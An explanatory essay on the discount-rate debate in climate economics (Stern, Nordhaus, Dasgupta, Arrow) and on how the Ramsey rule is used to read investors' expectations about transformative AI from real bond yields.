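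Beckerman and Hepburn accuse Stern of relying on a poor analogy. His review appeals to our attachment to our children and grandchildren, and concludes that a global planner shouldn't discount future generations. But parents who treat their own grandchildren equally still give less weight to other people's, and over many generations the same feeling would lead someone to care less about each more distant generation of descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn suggest that a person might give one reduced weight to the whole next generation, a lower one to the generation after that, and a small constant weight to everybody later. Because people of all ages are alive at once, averaging these steps across people would give a smooth curve that falls and then flattens out. Arrow cites a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues with a similar pattern, in which respondents valued benefits a hundred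 years away barely more than benefits two hundred years away.

Arrow supposes that each generation gives itself full weight and gives every later generation the same lower weight. No generation can bind the next, so each has to guess what its heirs will do with what it leaves them. He says the resulting path of saving looks like that of a planner with a constant δ, although no one in the model discounts that way.

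He doesn't work through the details, but a simple case shows how large this δ might be. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years, capital earns 3% a year, η = 1.5, and every generation gives each later one a third of the weight it gives itself. In equilibrium each generation passes on about 60% of its wealth. A unit that its heirs consume counts for one-third. A unit that the heirs pass on counts for a full unit in the first generation's eyes, because the heirs leave less than the first generation would like and each extra unit left is therefore especially valuable. The effective weight on the next generation is

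0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 0.74

which over 30 years is the same as δ = 1%. If each generation gave its successors half weight instead, the equivalent δ would be about 0.6%.

So Arrow's 1% is roughly the rate we would observe if each generation valued its descendants a third as much as itself. That does not settle whether the rate is justified. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what a person is obliged to do. Someone can hold that extra wellbeing in 2200 is exactly as good as extra wellbeing now, and also that nobody has to make every sacrifice that would bring it about. On this reading, agent-relative ethics limits how much climate policy can demand. It need not lower the value of the harm that the policy prevents, which is what a higher δ does.

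Beckerman and Hepburn also concede that loyalty to one's own group can turn into tribalism and racism, and that the moral habits Hume described developed before people could do much to the distant future. People learn to treat their contemporaries decently partly because their contemporaries can retaliate, which future generations can't. Beckerman and Hepburn object that Stern considered only one ethical view when there are other respectable ones, but they don't claim to have shown that his is wrong.

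### The case for observed rates

Nordhaus argued that spending on the climate should earn at least as much as the investments it replaces, whatever the ethics of δ. If capital earns 5.5% a year, a dollar invested now grows to about $245 in a century. A climate project that earns 1.4% a year turns it into about $4 of avoided damage. Somebody who cares deeply about people in the next century should prefer to leave them the $245. Arrow, who argues from the ethical side, accepts the core of this. He says that if the government could put its money into private investment at a constant return, it should judge public projects by that return.

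One of the argument's practical gaps is that the future receives the $245 only if every generation in between leaves the money invested. The IPCC says funds "could" go into projects whose proceeds would raise later generations' consumption, but no institution exists to hold such a fund for a hundred years, and each of Arrow's generations can spend what it inherits. Beckerman and Hepburn add that no government spans the generations, so nobody can compensate people harmed by warming out of the gains of those who avoided paying to prevent it.

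Another gap concerns where the money comes from. People consume most of their income, so taxes reduce consumption more than investment. Arrow cites a proposal that dates back to Otto Eckstein in 1957 to take a weighted average of the rate at which society discounts later consumption and the return on private capital. If 80 cents of each tax dollar come from consumption, discounted at 2%, and 20 cents from investment that earns 6%, the average is 2.8%.

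It is also hard to say which return is the market return. Arrow and his co-authors reported real returns of over 5% on shares in rich countries, 16% on World Bank projects and, in one study, 26% on primary education in developing countries. Arrow pointed out that Treasury bills had paid 1%. Much of the difference is a reward for bearing risk. In 1972 the US government told its agencies to require a 10% return on public investments, and in 1992 it cut the rate to 7%. It set both rates after studying corporate profits. Arrow called them indefensible even on descriptive grounds.

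Nordhaus's other argument was democratic. In his review of Stern he objected to an economist who acts as planner for the whole world and replaces the preferences people show in their own decisions with his own ethics. The worry is fair, and Beckerman and Hepburn partly share it. They ask why δ should come from the Stern Review, or from scientists or politicians, when most of the world's population may not hold the same views. They also think that if each person had one vote, a majority would probably put the present generation first.

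But market prices aren't a vote of that kind, since richer people have more influence on them. Prices also reflect only the choices of people now alive, and most of those choices concern their own lives over a few decades. Beckerman and Hepburn argue that we can therefore learn little from markets about preferences between generations. They add that someone may want to discount the future less as a citizen than as a saver, and that nobody would let voters' incomes decide the law on abortion or the death penalty. Studies of individual behaviour don't reveal preferences between generations either, because the rates they measure are very inconsistent.

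Stern later calls the market approach "fatally flawed" here, in *Ethics, equity and the economics of climate change*. He also considers working out what values would make governments' existing policies optimal. He finds the results too sensitive to the assumptions, and concludes that economists have to return to ethics.

The descriptive side seems right that a climate project has to be compared with other ways of helping the future, and that this comparison needs market returns. But it offers much less guidance on how strongly living people ought to care about people who aren't born yet. Nordhaus's first argument doesn't depend on δ, so it can't establish the value of δ.

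### Asking the experts

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. They asked separately about each term in the Ramsey rule and about the risk-free rate that governments should use for long-term public projects.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 1.1% |
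| Curvature, η | 1 | 1.35 |
| Growth, g | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | about 2.3% |

When Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts, the most common answer for δ was zero. Recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and about nine in ten accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. So the experts agreed much more on the overall rate than on its components.

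The experts also didn't just apply the Ramsey rule. Their median answers fit it well, since 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 gives 2.1%, close to the median recommended rate. Their mean answers don't, because 1.1 + 1.35 × 1.7 gives 3.4%, more than a point above the mean recommended rate. Drupp and colleagues confirmed from the individual answers that most experts recommended a rate different from the one their own values of δ, η and g implied. Some allowed for uncertainty, some for the growing scarcity of natural goods, and some for market returns. On average they thought ethical considerations should carry somewhat more weight than descriptive ones, and few wanted to use only one kind.

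*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023) reports a later survey in which the same four economists put similar questions to philosophers. The two groups of respondents differed over the ethical parameters but recommended similar discount rates, and therefore similar climate policies.

The average of expert opinions from such a survey can help an official who must choose a number and wants to avoid an eccentric one. Mintz-Woo accepts that the choice is a moral judgment but doubts that knowledge of moral theory is the relevant skill, because moral theories give little guidance on whether η should be 1.2 or 1.6. Beckerman and Hepburn's objection to philosopher kings also applies to a survey of two hundred experts.

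### How two governments chose

The British Treasury builds its discount rate from the separate terms of the rule. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, its manual for judging public projects, sets pure time preference at 0.5%, adds 1% for catastrophic risk, and takes η = 1 and g = 2%, which gives a rate of 3.5%. The 1% covers the sort of events Mintz-Woo had in mind, including disasters and technological changes that wipe out a project's benefits while leaving most people alive. If the Treasury used it as Stern used his 0.1%, as an annual risk of extinction, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction within a century. After 30 years the rate begins to fall in steps, to 3%, then 2.5%, and eventually 1%, to allow for uncertainty about the distant future.

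The United States takes its discount rates from markets. In 2003 the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, issued Circular A-4, guidance that told agencies to discount costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 3% was about the average real return on ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous thirty years, and the 7% was an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single main rate of 2%. It used the same method that had produced the 3%, but bond yields had fallen since 2003. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the new circular and reinstate the old one, so the official rates went back to 3% and 7%.

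| | Rate | $1 of damage in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| UK Green Book, 2022 | 3.5%, falling in steps | about 5 cents |
| US Circular A-4, 2003 and again from 2025 | 3% and 7% | 5 cents and 0.1 cents |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 | 2% | 14 cents |

Because the British rate falls in steps, it has nearly the same effect over a century as a constant 3%. The American case shows that a descriptive method still requires choices. Officials who agreed to copy the market could pick the return on bonds or the return on capital, and this choice changes the present value of a benefit a century away by a factor of more than fifty. They also had to decide how many years of yields to average.

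In September 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited twelve economists, including Arrow, Nordhaus and Weitzman, to advise on discounting for projects that affect future generations. Arrow, Portney and colleagues agreed that the Ramsey rule was a useful framework and that there were good theoretical reasons for a discount rate that declines over time. They found it much harder to say which values of δ and η to use.

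### Which δ belongs in a bond price?

Forecasts of AI from interest rates start from market prices, which already reflect investors' own δ, so whether investors *ought* to discount the future is irrelevant to them. A fund manager might agree with Ramsey and still sell bonds because her clients want to spend the money in 2030. If Stern's argument persuaded enough people to save more, interest rates would fall, and the fall would show up in the data. Until then, an argument that δ should be 0.1% is not evidence of the δ reflected in today's yields.

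The surveys don't help either, since Drupp and colleagues asked what governments should do with public money. With a real yield of 2.5% and η = 1, expected growth is 2.4% a year using Stern's δ, 2.0% using the survey median, and 1.0% using Nordhaus's 1.5%. These figures shouldn't be read as three estimates of what investors expect, because only Nordhaus's δ comes from market behaviour, and he fitted it to the return on capital, not to the yield on a safe bond.

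The main objection to using market rates in climate policy also loses its force when economists forecast AI from interest rates. Markets reflect living people's choices about their own next few decades, so they are a poor guide to what people today owe to those in the twenty-third century. But an economist who wants to know what living people expect from AI needs to observe those choices. Likewise, the extinction component of δ should be the risk that investors believe in and act on, even if it is nothing like the true risk, since that is the risk that affects bond prices.

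The remaining problem is measurement, because a bond yield gives only the sum δ + ηg. An economist using yields needs other evidence about investors, or conclusions that hold for any reasonable δ.

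## How did the dispute over the curvature of utility go?

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's near-zero δ but objected to his η of 1. At a seminar in November 2006, about a week after the Review came out, Dasgupta (2006) argued that its advice came more from views about fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, found the philosophers' case against pure time preference hard to rebut. But when δ is near zero, only η can reflect concern about inequality between generations, and Dasgupta thought η = 1 reflected very little.

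*Stern and the critics on discounting* (Quiggin 2006) defends the Review, but its dollar example illustrates Dasgupta's worry. Average world income was about $7,000 per person, and the Review projected about $100,000 in 2100. At η = 1, people today should give up $70 each if that gives each person in 2100 at least $1,000. At η = 2, each person in 2100 would have to gain about $14,300.

Arrow had argued that a δ of zero would make the present generation save far too much, so he raised δ. Dasgupta used nearly the same calculation to argue for raising η.

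### The saving-rate test

Dasgupta thought that large climate models made it impossible to see which parameter was responsible for a result, so he tested η in an economy simple enough to solve by hand. As in Arrow's economy, all wealth earns the same constant return r and growth comes only from saving. Dasgupta counts factories, skills, knowledge, health and natural resources as wealth.

If people save a share s of output, the economy grows at the rate sr. The Ramsey rule sets the best growth rate at (r − δ)/η, so the optimal saving rate is the one Arrow's economy gave:

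s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With r = 4% and Stern's δ of 0.1%, people should save 97.5% of output if η = 1, about 49% if η = 2, about 33% if η = 3, and about 24% if η = 4. Dasgupta called the 97.5% rate absurd and the others far more palatable.

Each year people consume the part of the return they don't save, which is r − g times their wealth. When η = 1, r − g equals δ, so they consume 0.1% of their wealth a year however productive it is. Dasgupta thought this alone was reason for alarm. In the first year they would consume 2.5% of output. For about 127 years, they and their descendants would consume less than under the plan for η = 3, and only people born later would consume more.

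Dasgupta favoured an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps higher. With δ near zero, this is close to the values in Nordhaus's third run of DICE, which gave a carbon price as low as Nordhaus's own.

### How Stern's defenders replied

The formula assumes no technical progress and no labour income separate from the return on wealth. Stern's defenders attacked both assumptions, and Stern complained that the model was very artificial.

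Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, argued that technical progress brings consumption up to 77.5% of output, which he called "far from absurd" in a reply that the website Econlib quoted. His number follows if progress supplies three of the 3.9 points of yearly growth without any saving. Saving then supplies only 0.9 points, which takes 22.5% of output at a 4% return. Dasgupta answered that he had already counted knowledge as wealth, so people paid for better technology by investing. He added that free progress on top of a constant return would let consumption grow faster than any constant rate, which no economy has managed for long.

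Labour income makes a difference of similar size. Michl's *Discounting Nordhaus* (2008) uses a model in which capitalists live on profits and workers spend all their wages. With η = 1 and no time preference, the capitalists save all their profits. If profits are 30% of national income, saving 97.5% of them comes to about 29% of income.

Kathryn Smith of the Australian government's Department of Climate Change gave the most thorough reply in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* (2009). She points out that in the growth model behind DICE, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. As people save more, r falls, and eventually further saving isn't worthwhile. The long-run optimal saving rate in that model can't exceed the share of income that goes to owners of capital, usually about 30%. In Dasgupta's economy, r doesn't fall as people save more, so the optimal saving rate stays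 at 97.5% for every later generation.

Smith then ran the 2007 version of DICE, without any climate policy, to see what the saving rates would be:

| δ | η | Saving rate in 2155 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 (Stern Review) | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 24% |
| 1.5% | 2 (Nordhaus) | 21% |

With the Review's values, saving never rose above 32%. Smith concluded that anyone who rejects Stern's parameters because they imply absurd saving rates has to defend the assumption of constant returns.

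Quiggin's reply is weaker than it looks. He argues that if society had an unlimited supply of riskless projects paying 4%, riskless bonds would also pay 4%, whereas they have usually paid 1% to 2%. This shows that Dasgupta's premise is false, but putting 2% into Dasgupta's formula lowers the saving rate only from 97.5% to 95%. The rate is absurdly high because the return is assumed to stay constant, and the level of that return hardly matters.

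Smith seems to have shown that Stern's values don't lead to absurd saving in an economy like ours. Constant returns would be more plausible in an economy where machines could do all human work, so the test still has some use. The replies didn't refute Dasgupta's smaller complaint that the Review should have reported results for other values of η. DeLong agreed with it and suggested a range from 1 to 5. Stern later said that with hindsight he would have used η = 2.

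### Why the evidence on η conflicts

Stern took η from studies of behaviour and δ from moral philosophy, a mixture that Dasgupta called "neither good economics nor good philosophy". An economist who relies only on behaviour still has to choose which behaviour to use, because η describes attitudes to inequality, risk and time.

In 1976 Stern himself estimated that an η of about 2 would justify British income tax rates. Foreign aid budgets suggest a much lower figure. Dasgupta estimates that average consumption in rich countries was about 20 times that in poor ones. A dollar is then worth 20 times as much to a poor person as to a rich one if η is 1, and 400 times as much if η is 2. Governments that believed this would give far more aid than they do. Dasgupta defends spending more on future victims of climate change than on today's poor, because rich countries are largely responsible for the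 warming and only partly responsible for present poverty. If he is right, aid budgets reflect beliefs about responsibility as well as curvature, so they don't give a direct estimate of η.

The same value of η can also look moderate in one setting and extreme in another. Suppose Quiggin's incomes belong to two groups alive today, and a programme takes $1,000 from somebody with $100,000 and, after administration and lost incentives, delivers a smaller sum to somebody with $7,000. At η = 1 the programme does good overall if $70 arrives, and at η = 2 it does so even if only $5 arrives, which few voters would accept. Yet in Dasgupta's economy η = 2 still implies a saving rate of 49%, more than almost any country saves.

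Attitudes to risk are even harder to fit. Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. American shares have historically returned about 7% a year after inflation and government bonds about 1%, and Quiggin says that plausible values of η explain at most half a point of this gap. An η high enough to explain the rest predicts too high a bond yield. Suppose consumption grows by 1.8% a year with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, roughly the American record over the past century. With η = 10, the growth term adds 18 points to the interest rate and the uncertainty term removes about 6.5, so riskless bonds should pay more than 11%.

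Saving behaviour gives another range for η, broadly 2 to 4 for American consumers, according to Dasgupta's account of a 1988 study by Robert Hall. Quiggin says studies of aggregate consumption imply an η close to zero, which seems to contradict Hall. But he also calls η the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/η, so he probably had in mind evidence that people barely shift their consumption when interest rates change. That evidence implies a high η.

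Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) tested whether these studies conflict because each person has a single attitude that the studies measured badly. In *Siblings, not triplets*, they asked more than 3,000 people about risk, about inequality between people alive now, and about inequality over time. The three sets of answers were only weakly correlated, so we can infer little about one attitude from a good estimate of another.

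### How risk reverses the effect of η

In a growing economy, a higher η means less concern for the future. If the future might be much poorer, a higher η can have the opposite effect.

Consider a dollar of consumption that will arrive in 100 years, with δ = 0. In one case, everybody knows that consumption will grow at 2% a year. In the other, there is also a 1% chance that a catastrophe leaves people with a tenth of today's consumption. The dollar's value today is its average marginal utility across the possible outcomes, relative to marginal utility now:

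| η | Certain growth of 2% | With a 1% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cents | 23 cents |
| 2 | 1.8 cents | $1.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 cents | $10 |

At η = 3, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption, so even a 1% chance of that outcome makes the future dollar worth about $10 now. This assumes that the dollar still arrives in that outcome, so the calculation applies mainly to climate policies that would still help people in the worst cases.

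Dasgupta found a milder version of the reversal when he made the return on wealth uncertain. Uncertainty adds roughly (η − 1) × variance/(2r) to the optimal saving rate. If returns average 4% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the optimal rate is about 61% at η = 2, 58% at η = 3 and 62% at η = 4. It rises with η once η is above roughly 2.8. With η = 3 and a standard deviation above about 17 points, no saving rate is optimal, because any rate below 100% can be improved by raising it, and at 100% nobody would ever consume anything. Dasgupta took this as a warning about formal models, and said one could reasonably want to spend more on the climate than Stern proposed without being able to justify it with such a model.

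Stern's team later reran PAGE, the model behind the Review, with different values of η. They also varied how steeply damage rises with temperature. With an exponent of 2, doubling the warming makes the damage four times as large, and with an exponent of 3 it makes the damage eight times as large. The table shows the cost of unchecked warming as an equivalent percentage cut in consumption, now and forever:

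| Damage exponent | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 2.5 | 16.5% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.3% | 29.1% |

At the two lower exponents, doubling η cuts the cost by about two-thirds, so Dasgupta was right that the Review's headline figure depended heavily on η. At an exponent of 3, the model's worst runs are so bad that aversion to risk almost cancels the effect of growth. Even the smallest figure, 3.3%, is more than the roughly 1% of income that Stern expected stabilisation to cost.

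Stated preferences suggest that people don't link risk and time the way the standard model does. The survey data in *Discounting versus risk aversion* show that people who are more averse to risk are willing to pay more for climate policy, and so are people with lower discount rates. In the standard model, greater risk aversion also raises the discount rate, as long as growth is fairly certain.

### Separating risk from time

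In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a form of preferences that uses one number, γ, for a person's aversion to risk and another, η, which now describes only her attitude to time. Economists call such preferences recursive because her wellbeing this year depends on her consumption this year and her wellbeing next year, which in turn depends on the year after.

She evaluates an uncertain future in two steps. First she replaces next year's uncertain wellbeing with the sure level she would find equally good, which is lower when γ is larger. Then she combines that level with this year's consumption, using δ and η as in the ordinary model. If γ = η, the two steps are equivalent to the ordinary model.

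When growth is lognormal and independent from year to year, the riskless interest rate becomes

r = δ + ηg − ½[γ(1 + η) − η] × (variance of growth)

When γ = η, the bracket equals η² and the formula reduces to the extended Ramsey rule. Raising risk aversion, γ, while holding η fixed lowers r without changing the effect of expected growth. Finance researchers commonly fit share and bond returns with η around 2/3 and γ between 8 and 10. With η = 2/3, γ = 9 and the American growth figures used above, growth adds 1.2 percentage points and risk removes 0.9, so r is 0.3 points above δ. In the single-parameter model with η = 10, r was more than 11 points above δ.

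Climate economists then tried separate parameters in their own models. Frank Ackerman, Elizabeth Stanton and Ramón Bueno (2013), in *Epstein–Zin Utility in DICE*, put values from finance into Nordhaus's model and found that the best policy was to cut emissions quickly. The results depended strongly on η but hardly at all on γ. They suspected γ mattered little because DICE represents catastrophic risk poorly. Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, built a small model around uncertain climate damage, in which a higher γ did raise the carbon price. The price started high and fell over time, partly because cutting emissions is worth less as insurance once people know more about the damage. In both models η affects the carbon price because it helps set the discount rate, while the importance of γ depends on how bad the worst outcomes can be.

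### The η in a bond yield

The formula with separate parameters multiplies expected growth by η alone, so a forecaster reading a bond yield needs the η that describes how people shift consumption over time. Studies of how consumption growth responds to interest rates, such as Hall's, measure this η directly, unlike studies based on tax schedules, aid budgets or insurance purchases. Dasgupta's saving test and the survey of experts, which found a median η of 1, both concern what societies ought to do.

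Risk aversion still affects the yield when growth is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter model an AI boom with γ = 3 and η = 1, in which expected long-run growth is about 7% a year but very risky. With η = 1, a certain rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the interest rate by five percentage points. In their model the riskless rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points. A forecaster who ignored the risk would infer far too little growth from the half-point rise.

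Chow and colleagues quote a range of 0.2 to 2 for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which puts η between 0.5 and 5. Leaving uncertainty aside, one extra percentage point of expected growth could therefore raise the real yield by half a point to five points.

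## How is the same equation used to infer when AI will arrive?

In a January 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey rule to work out what bond investors expected from AI. Most forecasts of transformative AI had come from surveys of AI researchers or projections of computing power. Ajeya Cotra, for example, estimated how much computing a human brain does and when computers would match it. Her median date was 2050, and she later moved it to 2040. Chow and colleagues wanted evidence from investors because investors lose money when they are wrong.

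### The argument

The essay considers two kinds of advanced AI. Aligned AI, which pursues goals that match human values, could raise growth from about 2% a year to 30% or more. People who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will do them much less good then. They would rather spend more now or borrow against future income, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the Ramsey rule, this is an increase in g.

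Unaligned AI pursues goals other than ours and, in the worst case, kills everyone. People who expect that have little reason to save, since nobody will be around to spend the money. In the Ramsey rule, δ includes the yearly chance of extinction, so a 5% yearly chance adds five percentage points to r.

Either expectation therefore raises interest rates. With δ = 1% and η = 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5% in their data, which begin in 1985.

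Long-term real rates were very low. The 30-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, but it had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and long-term real rates were too low.

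The authors leaned toward trusting the market because financial markets are usually good at combining what many people know. They estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. An inflation-linked bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 62 cents at a yield of 1.6% and 22 cents at 5%. An investor who borrows such a bond, sells it, and buys it back after yields rise keeps the difference. The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, so even someone who expects extinction could profit beforehand.

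But it may take a long time for other investors to change their minds. Someone who correctly expects transformative AI in twenty years might have to hold a losing position for fifteen, and few funds have clients who would wait that long. So low yields are better evidence against AI arriving within a few years than against AI arriving in the 2040s.

Share prices would be harder to interpret than interest rates. If dividends grow at the rate g forever, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, and r − g = δ + (η − 1)g, as in Weitzman's climate project. With δ = 1% and η = 2, a share is worth about 33 times its dividend if growth is 2%, and about 3 times if growth is 30%, because the higher interest rate outweighs the faster dividend growth. With η = 1, a share is worth 100 times its dividend whatever the growth rate, and with η below 1, faster growth raises that multiple. Expected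 extinction lowers share prices at any η. A rise in share prices therefore doesn't show how fast investors expect the economy to grow unless we already know η.

### How the argument changed

In the essay, Chow and colleagues claimed that explosive growth would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". In their November 2023 paper, they described three families of models in which this holds. The first has a single household that represents everybody, the second has many households that can't insure against every misfortune, and the third has overlapping generations that are born and die at different times.

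The June 2026 version has more qualifications. Andrews and Farboodi report that its appendix covers models in which investors expect faster growth but yields stay flat or fall. In some of these models, people judge their consumption against other people's. In others, people plan only a short way ahead, or the economy keeps producing new kinds of goods worth spending on. The 2026 version also emphasises that AI could make people less certain about their future consumption, which lowers rates. In the essay, the authors had said that uncertainty didn't change the core of the argument.

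The inference also depends on who gets the money. Chow and colleagues considered the objection that AI might enrich only a small group while everyone else keeps saving. They replied that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, so the newly rich would still push rates up by wanting to spend early, and that 30% growth across the whole economy would have to benefit most people anyway. Caleb Maresca of New York University has since built a model in which this reply fails. In the version of his abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may end up consuming less. Maresca's calibrated model doesn't show that this is happening, but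 it means economists can't tell from theory alone which way yields would move.

Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2026 that AI would probably raise them, because firms would want to invest more and households that expected higher wages would save less. He had already raised his estimate of the long-run rate a little. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will make production so cheap that the Fed can keep rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe this disagreement in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* and point out that Warsh's view effectively implies a lower long-run real rate despite faster productivity growth. The Ramsey rule implies a higher rate if faster productivity growth also makes consumption grow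 faster.

### Do real yields rise with expected growth?

Economists had found surprisingly little evidence that interest rates and growth move together. James Hamilton and colleagues in 2016 and Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues in 2024, among others, found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame the way researchers measured real rates. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers must subtract expected inflation from the yield, and estimates of expected inflation are poor. High expected growth should also go with high rates only over longer periods. Over a year or two, high rates go with low growth, because a central bank that sets rates too high slows the economy.

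The 2023 essay avoids the inflation problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. It compares their yields with growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the life of the bond, for the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991. Growth was higher when yields had been higher. The authors fitted a straight line through the pooled data, and it predicts 2.6% growth over ten years from a yield of 1.6%, and 0.7% growth from a yield of −0.2%. The line through those two points is approximately

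growth = 0.9% + 1.06 × yield

An extra percentage point on the yield therefore goes with about one extra percentage point of growth. In the Ramsey rule, this ratio of growth to yield is 1/η, so η is about 0.95, close to the 1 that Chow and colleagues assumed.

This line isn't a very good measure of preferences, because its intercept depends so much on what one corrects for. That is a reason to be wary of using its slope in place of an η chosen on ethical grounds or from studies of risk-taking. The line implies a δ of about −0.9%, which would mean that people care more about later wellbeing than about wellbeing now. Part of the explanation is that GDP growth includes population growth, whereas g is growth per person. If population grew by 1% a year, δ would be about 0.1%.

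The slope is also uncertain. The yearly observations overlap, so the data contain only about ten separate country-decades, and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. If yields also moved for reasons unrelated to growth, the line would be too flat and the estimate of η too high. Ageing populations may have lowered both yields and growth, in which case the Ramsey rule would not account for all of the fitted relationship. Chow and colleagues acknowledged these problems and said they were taking the line "far too seriously".

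Their November 2023 paper has stronger evidence. They compared changes in professional forecasts of long-term growth with changes in real rates. They also used patents as a source of news about growth, valuing each patent by how investors react when a company receives it. Such news is less likely to coincide with other influences on interest rates. Finally, they calculated real rates for 89 countries over about 30 years by subtracting inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. In each case, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds the same pattern across countries for both expected and actual growth.

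These tests are good evidence that expected growth raises long-term real rates when growth is in its usual range. None of the data come near 30% growth. If the fitted line continued that far, the yield would be about 28%, but nothing in the sample shows that it does. With η = 0.5 at high growth, the rate would be about half as large, and with η = 2, about twice as large.

Today's yield of 1.6% is well within the sample, but the sample contains no investors who expected explosive growth. To conclude that investors would have pushed yields up if they had expected 30% growth, we have to assume that the relationship between expected growth and yields holds far outside the data, and Maresca's model shows one way it might not.

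There is less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how existential risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Malawians who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in their farms. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less.

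In studies, people who expect to die sooner seem to invest less in their own future. But people who die early usually leave heirs, whom extinction would also kill, so the effect of extinction risk could be larger than these studies suggest. The risk of a disaster that people would survive can have the opposite effect, because they save more to prepare for it.

### If investors knew the date

Investors aren't certain about AI, but certainty makes the calculation simple. Suppose everybody knows how consumption will grow. The Ramsey rule then holds for a bond that pays out in T years, with average growth in place of g:

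r = δ + η × (average growth over the T years)

This lets us calculate the yield for any known arrival date. Suppose growth is 2% a year until transformative AI arrives and 30% afterwards. A 30-year bond would then yield:

| AI arrives after | Average growth over 30 years | δ = 1%, η = 1 (Chow and colleagues) | δ = 0.1%, η = 1 (Stern) | δ = 1.5%, η = 2 (Nordhaus, 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
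| 29 years | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| 25 years | 6.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| 20 years | 11.3% | 12.3% | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| 10 years | 20.7% | 21.7% | 20.8% | 42.8% |

For every set of parameters in the table, the yield would be higher than any in the authors' data if investors were certain that AI would arrive in 25 years. This conclusion is less secure at the bottom of the range that Chow and colleagues cite for η, because with η = 0.5 and δ = 0, arrival after 25 years gives a yield of only 3.3%.

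The same equation gives expected average growth when the yield is known. The next table does this for the main parameter pairs from the climate dispute, at yields of 1.6% (the yield at the end of 2022), 2.5%, and 5% (close to the highest real rate in the paper's data).

| | δ | η | Growth at r = 1.6% | Growth at r = 2.5% | Growth at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
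| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Median of the expert survey | 0.5% | 1 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| January 2023 essay | 1% | 1 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Nordhaus's third run | 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| DICE, 2007 version | 1.5% | 2 | about 0 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | −0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

No growth rate in the table is close to 30%. For a yield of 2.5% to imply 30% growth, η would have to be about 0.08, even with δ = 0. An extra dollar would then be worth only 6% less to a person who was twice as rich. With Stern's parameters, a yield of 2.5% is 0.4 points above what the rule gives for steady 2% growth. That difference is enough to account for about five months of 30% growth at the end of the 30 years.

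Several of the growth rates are implausibly low. With the 2007 DICE values, the yield at the end of 2022 implies that consumption per person would stay flat for thirty years, which few investors can have expected. This isn't very surprising, because Nordhaus fitted those values to the return on capital, which is higher than bond yields. The British 50-year bond yield of −2.4% is more extreme. With δ = 1% and η = 1, it would imply that consumption per person would shrink by 3.4% a year and be about 80% lower after fifty years. Demand from pension funds, which buy long-dated bonds to match the pensions they owe, probably explains much more of that yield than pessimism does.

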